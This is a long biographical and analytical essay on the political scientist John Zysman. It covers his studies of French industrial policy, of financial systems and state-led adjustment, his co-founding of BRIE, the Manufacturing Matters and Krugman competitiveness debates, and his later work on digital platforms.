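# John Zysman: political economist and co-founder of the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy

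## Training and early work on governments, finance and industry, to 1983

John Zysman (born 1946) is an American political scientist and professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, where he co-founded the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), a research group, in 1982. He began as a specialist on French industry, particularly electronics, and wanted to know why a powerful state could build up some industries and not others. That question, about what a country's institutions allow it to do with a new technology, also applied to his later subjects, including digital platforms and artificial intelligence.

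Zysman took his BA at Harvard and his PhD at MIT, and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1974 to teach European politics and political economy, according to ITIF's profile *John Zysman*. The reference entry *Zysman, John* adds that he was a lecturer at MIT for a year just before that, and a visitor at the London School of Economics in 1976–77. Political economy is the study of how political institutions and markets shape each other, including, for instance, who bears the losses when an industry declines and who had the power to decide that. Zysman's main subject within the field is industrial policy, which is government action meant to change which industries a country has or how well they compete. Examples include a subsidy to a chipmaker and a merger of car firms arranged by ministers.

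### The French state and its electronics industry

Zysman's article *Between the market and the state* (1975) was about French policy for electronics. His first book, *Political Strategies for Industrial Order* (1977), covered the French state's dealings with industry more generally.

The book's central finding was that French officials applied very similar policies to several industries and got quite different results, depending on how well the policies fit each industry. Looking back in *Governments, Markets, and Growth* (1983), Zysman explained that the industries had needed different solutions. Officials got roughly what they wanted where an industry needed the kind of thing the state was already doing, but the same methods failed elsewhere.

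*The French state in the international economy* (1977), an article in which Zysman drew heavily on the book, shows more clearly what the French state did well. He described a bureaucracy that could partly shelter itself from Parliament, influence firms directly and force the restructuring of industries it considered critical. Once officials stopped insisting on purely French operations, they could also bargain with multinational companies for substantive gains instead of the symbolic ones they had won earlier.

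The French government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to match American computing and protect French firms from takeover. *When does industrial policy fail and when can it succeed?* (Garcia Calvo and Hancké, 2025) reports that subsidies ran at 300 million francs between 1967 and 1975, then rose to 2 billion a year for several years, before the state quietly gave up in the early 1980s. Zysman argued in 1977 that French firms failed in computers because they relied on hierarchy and had little trust, while making computers required frequent, informal exchange between groups inside and outside the company.

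Garcia Calvo and Hancké call this explanation persuasive but doubt that it is enough, because French carmakers had the same hierarchies and still restructured successfully in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They put more weight on two other causes. Nobody in the mid-1970s could tell which kind of computer would win, so a single plan from Paris was a poor approach, and the French computer firms were already weak. All three scholars think the policy failed because the state's way of working did not suit the industry, but they disagree about which mismatch was responsible.

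### How finance widens or narrows what a government can do

The 1977 book left open where a state's power over private firms comes from. In 1983, Zysman argued that much of it comes from the way a country turns savings into investment.

A firm that lacks the cash to build a factory can sell shares or bonds on a capital market, or borrow from a bank. Shareholders who dislike the management can sell their shares if there is a busy secondary market, where existing securities are traded. A bank that has lent for five years cannot leave so easily, and it will press the managers to change course. Zysman called these two kinds of influence "exit" and "voice", terms that the economist Albert Hirschman had made familiar.

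Long-term lending also tends to involve the state. Banks lend money that depositors may withdraw at short notice, and a bank that has made long-term loans loses money if short-term interest rates rise. Governments that wanted more long-term lending therefore took on part of the risk, for example by letting banks exchange certain loans for cash at the central bank. A government that chooses which loans qualify has some say over which industries get credit.

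Who gets credit also depends on how interest rates are set. In a competitive market, the rate determines who borrows. Where a few large banks dominate, they have some freedom to choose their clients. If the government sets rates low, firms will ask for more credit than savers supply, and somebody has to choose among the applicants. Officials in such a system can hardly avoid favouring some industries over others, whatever their economic philosophy.

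Zysman combined these features into three types of national system and linked each to a pattern of industrial adjustment. He used "industrial adjustment" to mean how an economy responds when markets change, including who bears the cost.

| Financial system | Countries | What government can do | Expected adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital markets with competitive prices | United States, Britain | Set general rules; needs special authority to steer particular firms | Company-led: firms decide, and the market allocates gains and losses |
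| Credit with prices set by government | France, Japan | Favour chosen sectors and firms through routine lending | State-led: officials steer, and the politically weak bear the costs |
| Credit dominated by large banks | West Germany | Enlist the banks as allies, on terms the banks help to set | Negotiated between business, labour, finance and government |

In the figures Zysman used for the end of 1975, the bond market equalled 16 per cent of gross domestic product in France and 57 per cent in the United States. Long-term credit institutions accounted for about 33 per cent of lending to the non-financial sector in France, compared with 8 per cent in the United States.

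Selective credit mattered so much to Zysman because he thought an interventionist government has to be what he called a "player", one that pursues a particular result in a particular firm and offers or withholds favours to get it. Any government can regulate, as an umpire does, or administer a programme by fixed rules, but only a few also act as players. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, for instance, could refuse a company permission to import foreign technology, and it used that power to influence investment decisions that had little to do with imports.

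Zysman held that every state-led strategy needs discretion over credit, and that it needs no other form of discretion. Officials can use credit to influence any industry without new legal powers for each case. Credit also affects the firm's own calculations, which regulation usually cannot do. And since the money comes from the financial system and not from the budget, the legislature has little control over it. Taxes are clumsier, because a government cannot bargain over them firm by firm without giving up the principle of equal treatment. The American government needed a special law to rescue the aircraft maker Lockheed, and it met widespread opposition.

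### France against Britain

After the war, a group of French officials and politicians wanted rapid industrial growth, and much of traditional business did not. The modernisers were based in the Trésor, the division of the finance ministry that dealt with credit. They used it to prevail, then reformed the financial system in ways that strengthened their position. William Ricardo de Sá, who reviewed the book in the Brazilian journal *Nova Economia* in 1990, says in summary that the Trésor changed from a bank for the government to a bank for the economy. Credit did not always serve modernisation, and French policy was not uniform. Zysman records that makers of cotton and wool cloth won protection from foreign imports and from French producers of artificial fibres.

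British governments wanted growth too. The first postwar Labour government used physical controls over industry, which proved unworkable, and nationalisation, which left public companies as independent of ministers as private ones. In the 1960s Labour tried to copy French planning. Ministers could not use credit to steer industry, because British companies raised long-term money on the securities markets and the banks lent mainly for short periods, so they had to bypass the financial system and give out grants. New public institutions that paralleled or challenged private finance then became a political issue themselves. In Zysman's account, a widely shared wish for faster growth turned into a dispute over who would gain from it.

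Finance may not explain all of this, as De Sá also draws a more ordinary political explanation from the book. France had a long run of conservative governments committed to modernisation, while Britain alternated between two parties with opposed programmes, and the debate there became a rigid one between free markets and nationalisation. Zysman conceded that a historian can make a plausible case for a favoured cause by arranging the facts around it, without testing it, so he added Japan, West Germany and the United States to the comparison.

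The wider comparison helps only somewhat. Four of the five countries fit, the exception being Britain. Given its financial system, Britain should have had company-led adjustment, yet Zysman could not assign it to any pattern. His explanation was based on labour rather than finance. He argued that British unions were too strong to bypass but not organised to strike detailed bargains. Of the five countries, only West Germany has the third type of system. Zysman also acknowledged that he had sorted the countries by qualitative judgement, because comparable evidence across enough industries did not exist.

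Zysman himself raised the objection that French officials built their financial system in order to intervene, so that politics explains both the finance and the intervention. He replied that British officials inherited a financial system they could not turn to their purposes, while the existing French system gave the modernisers tools they would otherwise have lacked. This answer is reasonable for Britain but weaker for France, because the French modernisers rebuilt the system as they went.

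### What reviewers and later scholars made of it

De Sá accepted the framework and thought it was new in treating finance as the central institution, where others had looked to the bureaucracy or to coalitions of interests. He also stressed that state-directed credit is necessary for state-led adjustment but not sufficient. Italy had a financial system much like the French one, but, as Zysman noted, rival political factions there divided the power it conferred. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Governments, Markets, and Growth*, valued the book for offering "no panaceas for America", where industrial policy was then under debate.

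The sociologist Frank Dobbin disputed this kind of explanation. In *Metaphors for Industrial Rationality* (1992), he compared American and French policy for electronics, Zysman's first subject, and attributed the contrast to ideas rather than lasting administrative capacities. He argued that French officials planned because they believed that central coordination produced industrial growth, while Americans relied on markets because they understood growth differently. The two accounts are hard to separate using French evidence because the officials who believed in planning also controlled credit.

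Later research on French nuclear power supports Zysman's account of how the state used credit as a lever. Garcia Calvo and Hancké describe the Messmer Plan of 1974, which aimed to free France from imported energy and which parliament never debated. State-owned banks supplied cheap long-term credit. Of the estimated cost of 400 billion francs, commercial loans covered 42 per cent, the public electricity company EDF 50 per cent, and the state only 8 per cent. The programme therefore drew little on the state budget, much as one would expect from Zysman's 1983 argument.

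Their British case is more awkward for him. Labour arranged the merger that created the carmaker British Leyland in 1968 and nationalised the company in 1975, and over the years governments put in £11 billion at inflation-adjusted prices. Money was not what the firm lacked. Garcia Calvo and Hancké blame incompetent management, competing unions and subsidies that removed any pressure to improve. In their own theory finance is one of three institutions that matter, alongside those for skills and for innovation, and capable firms matter as much as all of these together. Zysman had allowed that firms' abilities affect the outcome, but his scheme gives them no comparable place. (He commented on drafts of their article, so it is not a wholly detached verdict.)

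Financial liberalisation was the harder test of the book's argument. Zysman had deliberately left international finance out, and he expected national systems to go on turning common shocks into different national results "unless international developments undermine these differences in the domestic channels". Such developments did undermine them in France, which no longer fits the second type. Garcia Calvo and Hancké report that French commercial banks are now private and tied into international networks, and that European Union rules came to forbid most direct subsidies. The German pattern lasted longer. Banks were still providing carmakers with patient capital, and sitting on their supervisory boards, as the industry moved up-market from the 1980s to the early 2000s.

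Since the pandemic the French government has renationalised EDF and announced a nuclear programme of some €50 billion, which it could do only after the European Union loosened its rules on subsidies. The government now needs explicit permission for this kind of intervention, which puts it closer to the position Zysman ascribed to Britain and America in 1983 than to the one he ascribed to France. His three types describe the advanced economies of about 1950 to 1980 well but today's rather badly. The underlying reasoning, that a government's options depend on how firms get their money, has lasted better, and the change in France's position is evidence for it.

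Zysman kept his original premise that institutions and political choices, not technology or markets alone, decide how an economy changes. In November 2023, forty years after the book, he and the Berkeley economist Laura Tyson defended the new American industrial policy in a Project Syndicate commentary, arguing that a government-led strategy can promote competition and innovation in markets.

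## BRIE and the case for manufacturing, from 1982

In *Governments, Markets, and Growth*, Zysman had asked what a government can do to change its own industries. At the Berkeley Roundtable, he studied what happens to a rich country when foreign firms become better at manufacturing, a problem that worried Americans more at the time.

Zysman founded BRIE in 1982 with Stephen Cohen and Michael Borrus, as American firms were losing markets to Japanese ones. *Global Competition* presents the findings of President Reagan's Commission on Industrial Competitiveness. Productivity was growing five times as fast in Japan as in the United States, and Japanese industry was already more productive in cars, steel, and electrical and precision machinery. Cohen and Zysman wrote a volume of the commission's report with the economists David Teece and Laura Tyson.

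BRIE studied how far a country's place in world trade depends on the way it develops and uses technology. In a 1988 working paper by Cohen and Zysman, *Manufacturing Innovation and American Industrial Competitiveness*, BRIE described its work as "policy-oriented studies of the interaction of high-technology development and the international economy". It studied one industry at a time and sold the results as cheap working papers. By 1988 these covered microchips, telephone networks, biotechnology, office work in insurance and the Italian clothing firm Benetton.

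The German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, helped pay for the papers. In 1988 the MacArthur Foundation gave $203,148 for a thirteen-month project on technology, the economy and security. Zysman directed it, and his collaborators included Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, and Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, an electrical engineer.

### Cohen, Borrus and Tyson

Cohen, a professor of regional planning who had taught at Berkeley since 1968, shared Zysman's interest in France and had written a book on French economic planning. ITIF lists the White House, the Commerce Department and several congressional committees among his consulting clients.

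Borrus had a Harvard law degree and wrote much of BRIE's early work on microchips and telecommunications. He also taught in Berkeley's engineering college. According to his profile at NCWIT, an American organisation for women in computing, he co-founded BRIE and later moved into venture capital, where he started the firm XSeed Capital.

Tyson was writing for BRIE by 1984, though she was not one of its three founders. Her early papers there included one on Hungary and Yugoslavia. She then moved to trade in high technology, the subject of her book *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992). President Clinton made her chair of his Council of Economic Advisers in 1993. She has continued to write with Zysman, and they published a paper on artificial intelligence, *Automation, AI & Work*, in 2022.

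### The crop duster and the factory

Cohen and Zysman published *Manufacturing Matters: The Myth of the Post-Industrial Economy* in 1987. The "myth" was the belief that economies develop by leaving old sectors behind. In this view, agriculture gives way to industry, and industry then moves to poorer countries while the rich ones live on services and high technology. People who believe this see a factory closing as a sign of progress, or at least as nothing to worry about.

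Cohen and Zysman thought this was bad history. In the 1988 paper, which restates the book's case, they pointed out that America never gave up farming or sent it abroad. Farmers replaced workers with machines, chemicals and education, and output rose.

Their best-known example is the crop duster, the pilot who sprays fields from the air. The pilot depends on farmers for work, but employment statistics count the pilot as a service worker. When farm jobs fall and service jobs rise, those statistics can therefore make it look as though services have replaced farming. If the farm moves offshore, the pilot's work goes with it, as does the work of the vet who treats large animals. Cohen and Zysman held that many well-paid services depend on factories in the same way, on a far larger scale. They called such ties between activities linkages, meaning that a country that loses one activity tends to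 lose the other.

Cohen and Zysman also argued that an individual company funds its next round of research with the profits from selling its last product in volume. If it cannot manufacture competitively, it has to sell its ideas instead, and a laboratory design fetches less than a prototype, which fetches less than a product with an established market. A strong manufacturer can therefore buy other people's inventions cheaply and take most of the profit. Cohen and Zysman thought this had happened to American makers of consumer electronics, which failed to produce one generation of goods competitively and so had little part in the next.

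### How many jobs depend on factories?

In June 1987 the *Los Angeles Times* article *Manufacturing Is the Economic Heart* reported Cohen and Zysman's estimate that at least 50 per cent of non-farm jobs depended on American manufacturing. Factories directly provided about 20 per cent. The rest were service jobs, including those of truckers who carried half-finished goods between plants, people who repaired production equipment, accountants, and the insurers and lawyers who dealt with injured workers.

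The estimate implies one and a half dependent service jobs for every factory job, or about 30 million service jobs in all. It rests on a judgement about which jobs would disappear with the factories. A more formal calculation from the same period gives a much smaller number. In *Has Manufacturing's Presence in the Economy Diminished*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary that cites the book, Eberts and Swinton (1988) used tables of what each sector buys from the others. They estimated that an extra million dollars of manufacturing output would have added 2.01 service workers in 1947 and 2.81 in 1987. Applied to all of American manufacturing, the later figure gives very roughly six million jobs.

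That total is certainly too low, because Eberts and Swinton counted only first-round purchases and left shops, finance and communications out of their definition of services. Still, to reach Cohen and Zysman's figure, the missing sectors would have to add about four times as many jobs as Eberts and Swinton counted. Eberts and Swinton's results do support the direction of the argument, since a given amount of factory output used more service workers in 1987 than forty years earlier.

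Counting dependent jobs also leads to double counting. Factories need banks, software and transport as much as these need factories, so the same method could count some factory jobs as dependent on banks. Adding up every sector's dependent jobs would give a total far larger than the number of jobs that exist.

The more important issue is whether services leave when factories do. A factory may buy a lot of software from programmers who live far away. The US Commerce Department's *Engines of Growth* (1995) discussed BRIE's argument by name and found it persuasive as common sense but resting on "a narrow base of evidence". It was unclear which services had to be near their customers, or whether the tie was equally strong in every country. The department's economists also noticed an inconsistency. People who held that manufacturing matters sometimes objected to foreign-owned plants in America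 because the well-paid service jobs stayed in the owner's home country, which would mean that those services had not followed production.

Later evidence mostly goes against the strong version of the claim. Manufacturing's share of American employment fell from more than a quarter in 1977 to less than a tenth in 2019. Delgado, Kim and Mills report in *The Servicification of the US Economy* that, over the past few decades, services sold to other organisations grew at an unprecedented rate and came to hold a disproportionate share of science and engineering jobs. Apple closed its own factories and kept design, engineering and marketing. Some of these services may depend on factories in Asia, but that would mean the links survived overseas production, and Cohen and Zysman warned that they would break.

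The weaker version of the argument has held up. Services made up 25.3 per cent of American manufacturers' purchased inputs in 2011, and 47.6 per cent in computers and electronics, according to the USITC's *Services' Contribution to Manufacturing*. Some of that work has to be done on site, so a town that loses its plant will also lose the people who repaired the machines.

### Why American factories fell behind

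Much of *Manufacturing Matters* is about how firms produce, and on this subject Cohen and Zysman blamed organisation more than technology. American companies had built their success on mass production, using specialised machines to make large volumes of standard goods. The country had won a war and grown rich with this system, so managers, unions and business schools had organised their work around it. Japanese firms, meanwhile, had learned to improve their processes continually and bring out new models quickly.

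The most striking evidence came from a 1986 study by Ramchandran Jaikumar of the Harvard Business School, which Cohen and Zysman summarised. Jaikumar compared how American and Japanese firms used flexible manufacturing systems, groups of programmable machines that can switch from making one part to another. The systems were about the same size, averaging seven machines in America and six in Japan.

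| Average use of each system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts made | 10 | 93 |
| Yearly volume of each part | 1,727 | 258 |

The Japanese firms also introduced new products at 22 times the American rate. American managers had bought machines designed for variety and used them for mass production. Zysman had similarly argued that French computer makers failed because their hierarchies did not suit the technology.

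Cohen and Zysman conceded that they had "only limited systematic evidence" that production differed sharply between countries, or that the differences determined which firms succeeded. But a few pages later they called their case "strong enough to require refutation rather than demonstration". That claim is hard to accept when the evidence is a collection of case studies and two narrower comparisons.

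Cohen and Zysman also expected little help from a weaker dollar. It had lost about half its value against the yen since 1985, yet the monthly trade deficit did not begin to fall until the end of 1987. They argued that firms that had lost the skills and suppliers for a product would not quickly regain them just because prices had changed. By 1995 the Commerce Department was describing a "remarkable competitive resurgence" in American manufacturing, which it attributed partly to exchange rates. Cohen and Zysman had acknowledged that some American firms were already changing how they worked, but they were too pessimistic about the rest.

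### From national security to "Wintelism"

*The Highest Stakes* (1992), which Zysman wrote with Borrus, Wayne Sandholtz and several others, applied the linkage argument to defence. For much of the Cold War, the American military paid for new technology that civilian firms later adopted. Zysman and his colleagues thought this flow was reversing, as makers of consumer goods began to develop components that weapons would need. A country that no longer made video cameras might then have to buy parts for its missiles from abroad. It would risk losing its "supply base", meaning the components, materials and equipment available to its firms, and the working relationships between the makers and users of those goods.

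The personal computer led Borrus and Zysman to revise their ideas about where power in an industry lies. In 1997 they described "Wintelism", named after Microsoft's Windows and the chipmaker Intel. In the car industry, the final assembler had usually controlled its suppliers. But computer assemblers competed fiercely to sell nearly identical machines, while Microsoft and Intel set the standards that every machine had to meet and took much of the profit. American companies left a growing share of production to supplier networks in Asia, and so depended less on their Japanese rivals for parts. BRIE's publications at eScholarship include several studies of such networks, among them one by Dieter Ernst and Paolo Guerrieri on East Asian electronics and one by Gary Fields on Dell.

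This discovery was awkward for Cohen and Zysman, who ran BRIE and had subtitled a 1988 working paper "You Can't Control What You Can't Produce Competitively". Microsoft largely controlled the personal computer without making one. Intel fits the older view better, because it manufactured its own processors very well. A narrower claim survives, that a country needs a hold on some part of production that others cannot easily replace. That part may be a component or a piece of software and need not be the assembly line.

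### The economists' objections

Economists had been impatient with *Manufacturing Matters* from the start. In his 1987 review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, Robert Solow of MIT accepted that America could not pay for its imports with services alone, and he found the linkage argument convincing. He was much less impressed by the book's explanation of what had gone wrong. He thought that several of its "hypotheses" were truisms and that its authors knew no better than he did why Japan and West Germany had overtaken American industry.

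Solow's sharpest criticism was that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, despite the revolution in automated production that Cohen and Zysman proclaimed. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote, a line that became far more famous than the book. Cohen and Zysman had already argued that the gains would depend on how well firms used the machines. This is reasonable, and American productivity growth did pick up in the later 1990s, but the argument is consistent with any rate of growth.

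Jagdish Bhagwati (1989), a leading defender of free trade, was ruder. In the *Journal of Economic Literature* he called the two men BRIE's "resident gurus" and joked that they enjoyed French cheese but got goose pimples from their Japanese video recorders.

The most serious attack came from Paul Krugman (1994), who disputed the idea that nations compete as companies do in his *Foreign Affairs* article *Competitiveness*. He took the most popular definition of competitiveness from Tyson, who considered a country competitive if it could sell goods that stood up to foreign competition while its people's living standards rose sustainably. Cohen and Zysman had defined it in much the same way in 1988.

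Krugman began with a country that hardly trades. Its living standards depend on its own productivity, not on whether foreigners are improving faster. Trade could change this if the country had to keep cutting its export prices to pay for imports, because its people could then buy less with what they produced. Krugman tested for this with two official series. Real gross national product (GNP) measures what Americans produce, while "command GNP" measures what they can buy with it, by valuing exports at the price of imports.

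| Average yearly growth per hour worked | 1959–73 | 1973–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Production (real GNP) | 1.85% | 0.73% |
| Purchasing power (command GNP) | 1.87% | 0.65% |

Growth in purchasing power slowed sharply after 1973, but growth in production slowed nearly as much. Krugman attributed 91 per cent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth to weaker productivity at home. Foreign competition could account for only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. He also rejected the economist Lester Thurow's claim that lost factory jobs explained a 6 per cent fall in real wages. Even if a million workers had each lost a 30 per cent wage premium, the average wage would have fallen by less than 0.3 per cent.

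Cohen replied in *Foreign Affairs* with "Speaking Freely", and Krugman answered him and other critics in "Proving My Point". The Council on Foreign Relations, which publishes the journal, collected the exchange in *Competitiveness: An International Economics Reader* (1994).

Krugman won the argument on the question he had set, which was whether competitiveness explained why American incomes had stagnated. By the available figures, it explained almost none of the stagnation, and nobody at BRIE had produced better figures. He was also right that a richer Japan did not have to mean a poorer America. BRIE's writers often used the language of battle, which hid that the two countries were each other's customers.

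Krugman's test does not address the linkage argument, however. If a country lost a factory and nearby engineers and suppliers stopped learning from it, the harm would appear as slower productivity growth at home, which is where Krugman found most of the slowdown. His figures cannot show whether manufacturing decline was one of the causes. They don't support Cohen and Zysman either, who had the burden of showing that the effect was large.

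The two sides were closer on remedies than their quarrel suggests. In 1988 Cohen and Zysman rejected both wage cuts and lasting protection, and recommended investment in science, education and the spread of technology. Krugman wrote a "generally favorable" review of Tyson's *Who's Bashing Whom?*, according to the Cato Institute's review of *Pop Internationalism*, the collection where he eventually published it.

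ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank that takes the competitiveness side, later cited the loss of ten million manufacturing jobs and 10 per cent unemployment against Krugman's article. This rebuttal is weak, because American factories lost 3.4 million jobs between 2000 and 2007 and another 2.3 million in the recession that followed, well short of ten million, and a financial crisis largely caused the high unemployment of 2011.

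### Industrial policy returns

Solow had complained that *Manufacturing Matters* gave a presidential candidate nothing concrete to do. Tyson and Zysman were more practical when a global chip shortage revived the subject. In a July 2021 column for Project Syndicate, they set out a four-part strategy for a secure supply of semiconductors. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, they argued that the joint response of America's allies could become the basis for industrial collaboration among them. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act that July, which provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. In November 2023, Tyson and Zysman defended the new policy against its critics.

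The case for subsidising chips rests more on the security argument in *The Highest Stakes* than on the crop duster example, which linked service jobs to production. American firms still designed many of the world's best chips, as one would expect under Wintelism, but they relied on a few factories in East Asia to make them. A government may reasonably pay to reduce that risk even if no service job depends on the result. This is consistent with Krugman's article, which excluded rivalry for status and power from its argument. Security does not justify subsidies for manufacturing in general, though, because much of what factories make has no military use.

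The broader case has defenders too. In *Against Manufacturing Doomerism*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Tucker and Dye-Furstenberg (2026) name *Manufacturing Matters* as a forerunner. Manufacturing employed only 7.5 per cent of Americans in 2024, but they found that it spent more on research and exported more than any other sector. They estimate that each new factory job supports four times as many jobs elsewhere as a new job in another sector. Like the 1987 estimate, this measures how much factories buy and what their workers spend, but does not show how many of those jobs would have existed anyway.

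The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik has moved the other way. He once urged poor countries to industrialise, and in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic* (2026) he explains why he stopped. Factories used to lift poor countries because they could employ large numbers of people with few skills. Modern factories need skills and technology that poor countries lack, so they tend to be highly productive but employ few people. Rodrik estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers are in jobs that neither require a university education nor face international competition. He would rather raise productivity in the services where many of them work.

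This is mostly a different claim from Cohen and Zysman's. They were writing about a rich country that already had an industrial base, and they expected machines to replace factory workers as they had replaced farm workers. Rodrik doubts that poor countries can build such a base, though he still thinks broad industrialisation would be desirable if it were feasible. His 2025 column on Europe is closer to their subject. Social Europe summarises it as saying that manufacturing "can't create jobs anymore", which is an objection to factories as employers and not to their value for research or defence.

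His example of Mexico is more troublesome for Cohen and Zysman's argument. Mexico's manufactured exports have increased more than tenfold since 1994, but its productivity has declined. The country gained factories, but the rest of its economy did not develop with them. This does not refute Cohen and Zysman, who had argued only that a country that loses its factories will lose the services tied to them. It does suggest that linkages depend on what local firms and workers can supply.

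## From the digital economy to digital platforms, 2000 to 2022

BRIE's researchers had learned from Microsoft's power over personal computer makers that a firm could dominate an industry through software. From 2000, Zysman and his colleagues studied how software was changing other industries.

In *Tools for Thought* (2000), Cohen, Zysman and the Berkeley economist Bradford DeLong wrote that computers and networks amplify brainpower much as the machines of the Industrial Revolution amplified muscle. They saw computing as a source of new tools for every industry rather than as one more industry like cars or steel, and they thought the gains came from changes in business organisation as much as from the technology. They could measure the technology's progress, with the capability of chips doubling every eighteen months, but they admitted that the changes in organisation were harder to measure.

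They also credited computing with the recent surge in American productivity. The surge was real but did not last. By 2018 Zysman accepted, for the sake of argument, the economist Robert Gordon's finding that labour productivity had grown by no more than 1.3 per cent a year since 2007, compared with 2.0 per cent from 1891 to 2007. He suggested that good methods might be spreading too slowly, citing an OECD study in which the leading tenth of firms in each sector kept improving while the rest lagged.

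Zysman's work on services connects his studies of factories to his studies of software. Economists had long thought that productivity hardly rises in services. In *Services with Everything*, Zysman, the computer scientist Stuart Feldman and three others argued that this changes once people can write down a service as a set of rules, because a computer can then carry out part of it. Firms have to design and build such systems, often with investment on an industrial scale, so the authors counted software-run services as a form of production. They called the old debate over whether factory jobs are better than service ones "increasingly irrelevant", a striking claim from a co-author of *Manufacturing Matters*. The idea of linkage survived in a new form, however, as manufacturers began to sell goods and services together. Makers of port cranes, for instance, often sell port management too.

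The chapter appeared in *The Third Globalization* (2013), which Zysman edited with the political economist Dan Breznitz. The book is about whether rich countries can stay rich when firms can split production into stages and spread them around the world. Steve Coulter (2013), who reviewed it for the London School of Economics, describes the editors' "double bind": governments have to free markets to encourage new firms, but also have to keep correcting those markets. As in Zysman's 1983 book, countries responded differently to the same pressure. One contributor found France unable to direct industry as it once had and unwilling to confront the interests that blocked market reform, while the Nordic countries were adapting by consensus. Coulter admired the book but doubted that states can always do what the editors require of them, since governments that try to pick winners may end up protecting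 failing businesses.

### Martin Kenney and the platform economy

Zysman's main collaborator on platforms was Martin Kenney, a professor of community and regional development at the University of California, Davis, who became co-director of BRIE. Kenney writes about entrepreneurship and technological competition in the West and China. In 2015 he and Zysman introduced the term "platform economy" in a paper for a conference of the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship. They developed the idea in *The Rise of the Platform Economy*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in spring 2016.

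Enthusiasts were then talking about a "sharing economy" and critics about a "gig economy". Kenney and Zysman wanted a more neutral term, because they thought the label would influence how people studied and regulated these companies. They objected to "sharing" in particular because Uber and Airbnb make money from other people's work, cars and homes.

Kenney and Zysman used the word "platform" in two senses. In computing, a platform is a stable base with shared tools and interfaces, on which outsiders can build what they want, as developers do when they write apps for Android. More loosely, a platform is any online arrangement whose algorithms organise dealings between people. Uber qualified only in the loose sense, because as far as they knew nobody outside the company could use it to set up, say, a pizza delivery fleet. They adopted the loose sense and conceded that the category had no clear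 definition yet. They then described five kinds of platform.

| Kind | Examples | What the owner offers |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms for platforms | Apple's iOS, Google's Android, Amazon Web Services | Operating systems and rented computing power |
| Online tools | GitHub, Zenefits | Shared software; personnel tools for small firms |
| Work | LinkedIn, Upwork, Amazon Mechanical Turk | Access to workers, or to people who will do single tasks |
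| Retail | Amazon, eBay, Etsy | A marketplace for goods |
| Services | Airbnb, Lyft, Kickstarter | A marketplace for rooms, rides or finance |

The kinds overlap. Amazon owns businesses in three of them, and a company that sells rides also organises drivers' work. The first kind makes the others cheaper to start, because a new firm can rent computing power by the hour instead of buying machines.

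### Who earns what

Platform owners usually take a cut of each transaction or sell advertising. Kenney and Zysman were more interested in what happens to everyone else's income, which depends on a person's position.

The platform owner's direct employees are few and well paid, and many hold shares. Google had about 50,000 employees in 2014 and revenues of $66 billion, or about $1.3 million per employee. Drivers and other contractors can choose their hours but rarely receive benefits such as health insurance or a pension. People who post videos, apps or self-published books earn only if the public takes an interest, like artists who leave paintings with a gallery. A few become rich, but most earn little or nothing.

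Kenney and Zysman saw a precedent for contract work in the "putting-out" system, in which merchants, before factories existed, sent materials to people who made shoes or clothing at home. They thought modern platforms had far more control over pay and the organisation of work than those merchants did, even though the platforms claimed to be only intermediaries. They also argued that many platforms owed their advantage partly to avoiding rules that established competitors had to follow. Because many of these markets end up with one or two survivors, the owner of a surviving platform can squeeze the drivers, sellers or customers who made it valuable.

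Uber is their clearest case. Where a city regulates taxis, public officials have a say in fares. Uber took government out of the rate-setting, and a driver reaches its customers only through its app. A small example comes from Kenney, Zysman and Bearson (2020), in *What Polanyi Teaches Us about the Platform Economy and Structural Change*. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick believed that tipping created "friction", so the original app had no way to add a tip. Drivers could not negotiate over this, and had to wait until the company changed the software. (The paper dates the change to 2018, but the news report it cites is from June 2017.)

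Other rules matter more to a driver's income. *Understanding work in the online platform economy* (Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman, 2023) summarises research by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who found that Uber required drivers to accept passengers without knowing their destination and could deactivate the accounts of those who cancelled unprofitable trips. This is good evidence that the company controls how its drivers work, but it doesn't show whether they are worse off than taxi drivers were. Kenney and Zysman raised that only as a question in 2016, and acknowledged that competition from Lyft might limit what Uber could impose.

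### Why technology does not settle the outcome

Kenney and Zysman rejected technological determinism, the view that a technology determines its social effects. They wrote that electricity grids, call centres and technical standards had all turned out differently in different countries. Platforms also differ greatly in who owns or manages them and in how they distribute their benefits. Wikipedia's contributors manage it under rules reached by consensus, a Danish agricultural platform belongs to the farmers who use it, and Uber at the time belonged to a small group of founders and venture capitalists.

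If outcomes vary this much, governments and companies have choices. Companies can treat workers as a cost to contain or an asset to develop. Governments can decide who bears the risk when work becomes less secure. Kenney and Zysman were drawn to Denmark, where employers have wide freedom to adjust their workforce and the state provides training, job placement and a basic income. They suggested that such protection might encourage people to take risks, though many Americans assumed it would make them passive.

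Two of Kenney and Zysman's own observations limit this argument. If platform markets tend towards a single winner, choices made late may matter little. And "code is law", as the lawyer Lawrence Lessig had argued. Users can do only what the software permits, so a statute may have little effect until somebody rewrites the software. Kenney and Zysman accepted both points and concluded that technology shapes the choices but doesn't determine them. Their position is sensible, but it doesn't identify which choices are still open to a government.

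### Five responses

The magazine published four responses that summer as *Assessing the Platform Economy*. The bluntest came from a vice president of the Center for Global Enterprise in New York, who found the essay too American and too concerned with labour. The vice president estimated that leading American platforms had earned about fifteen times as much profit over five years as European ones. The American companies were investing much of that profit in new technology, which the vice president thought could affect whole countries' competitiveness, while their effect on employment relations was "marginal". The vice president also thought the essay had too little on how platforms draw innovation from outside developers. The criticism was fair, and a little surprising given that Zysman had co-founded BRIE, which had spent years studying national competitiveness.

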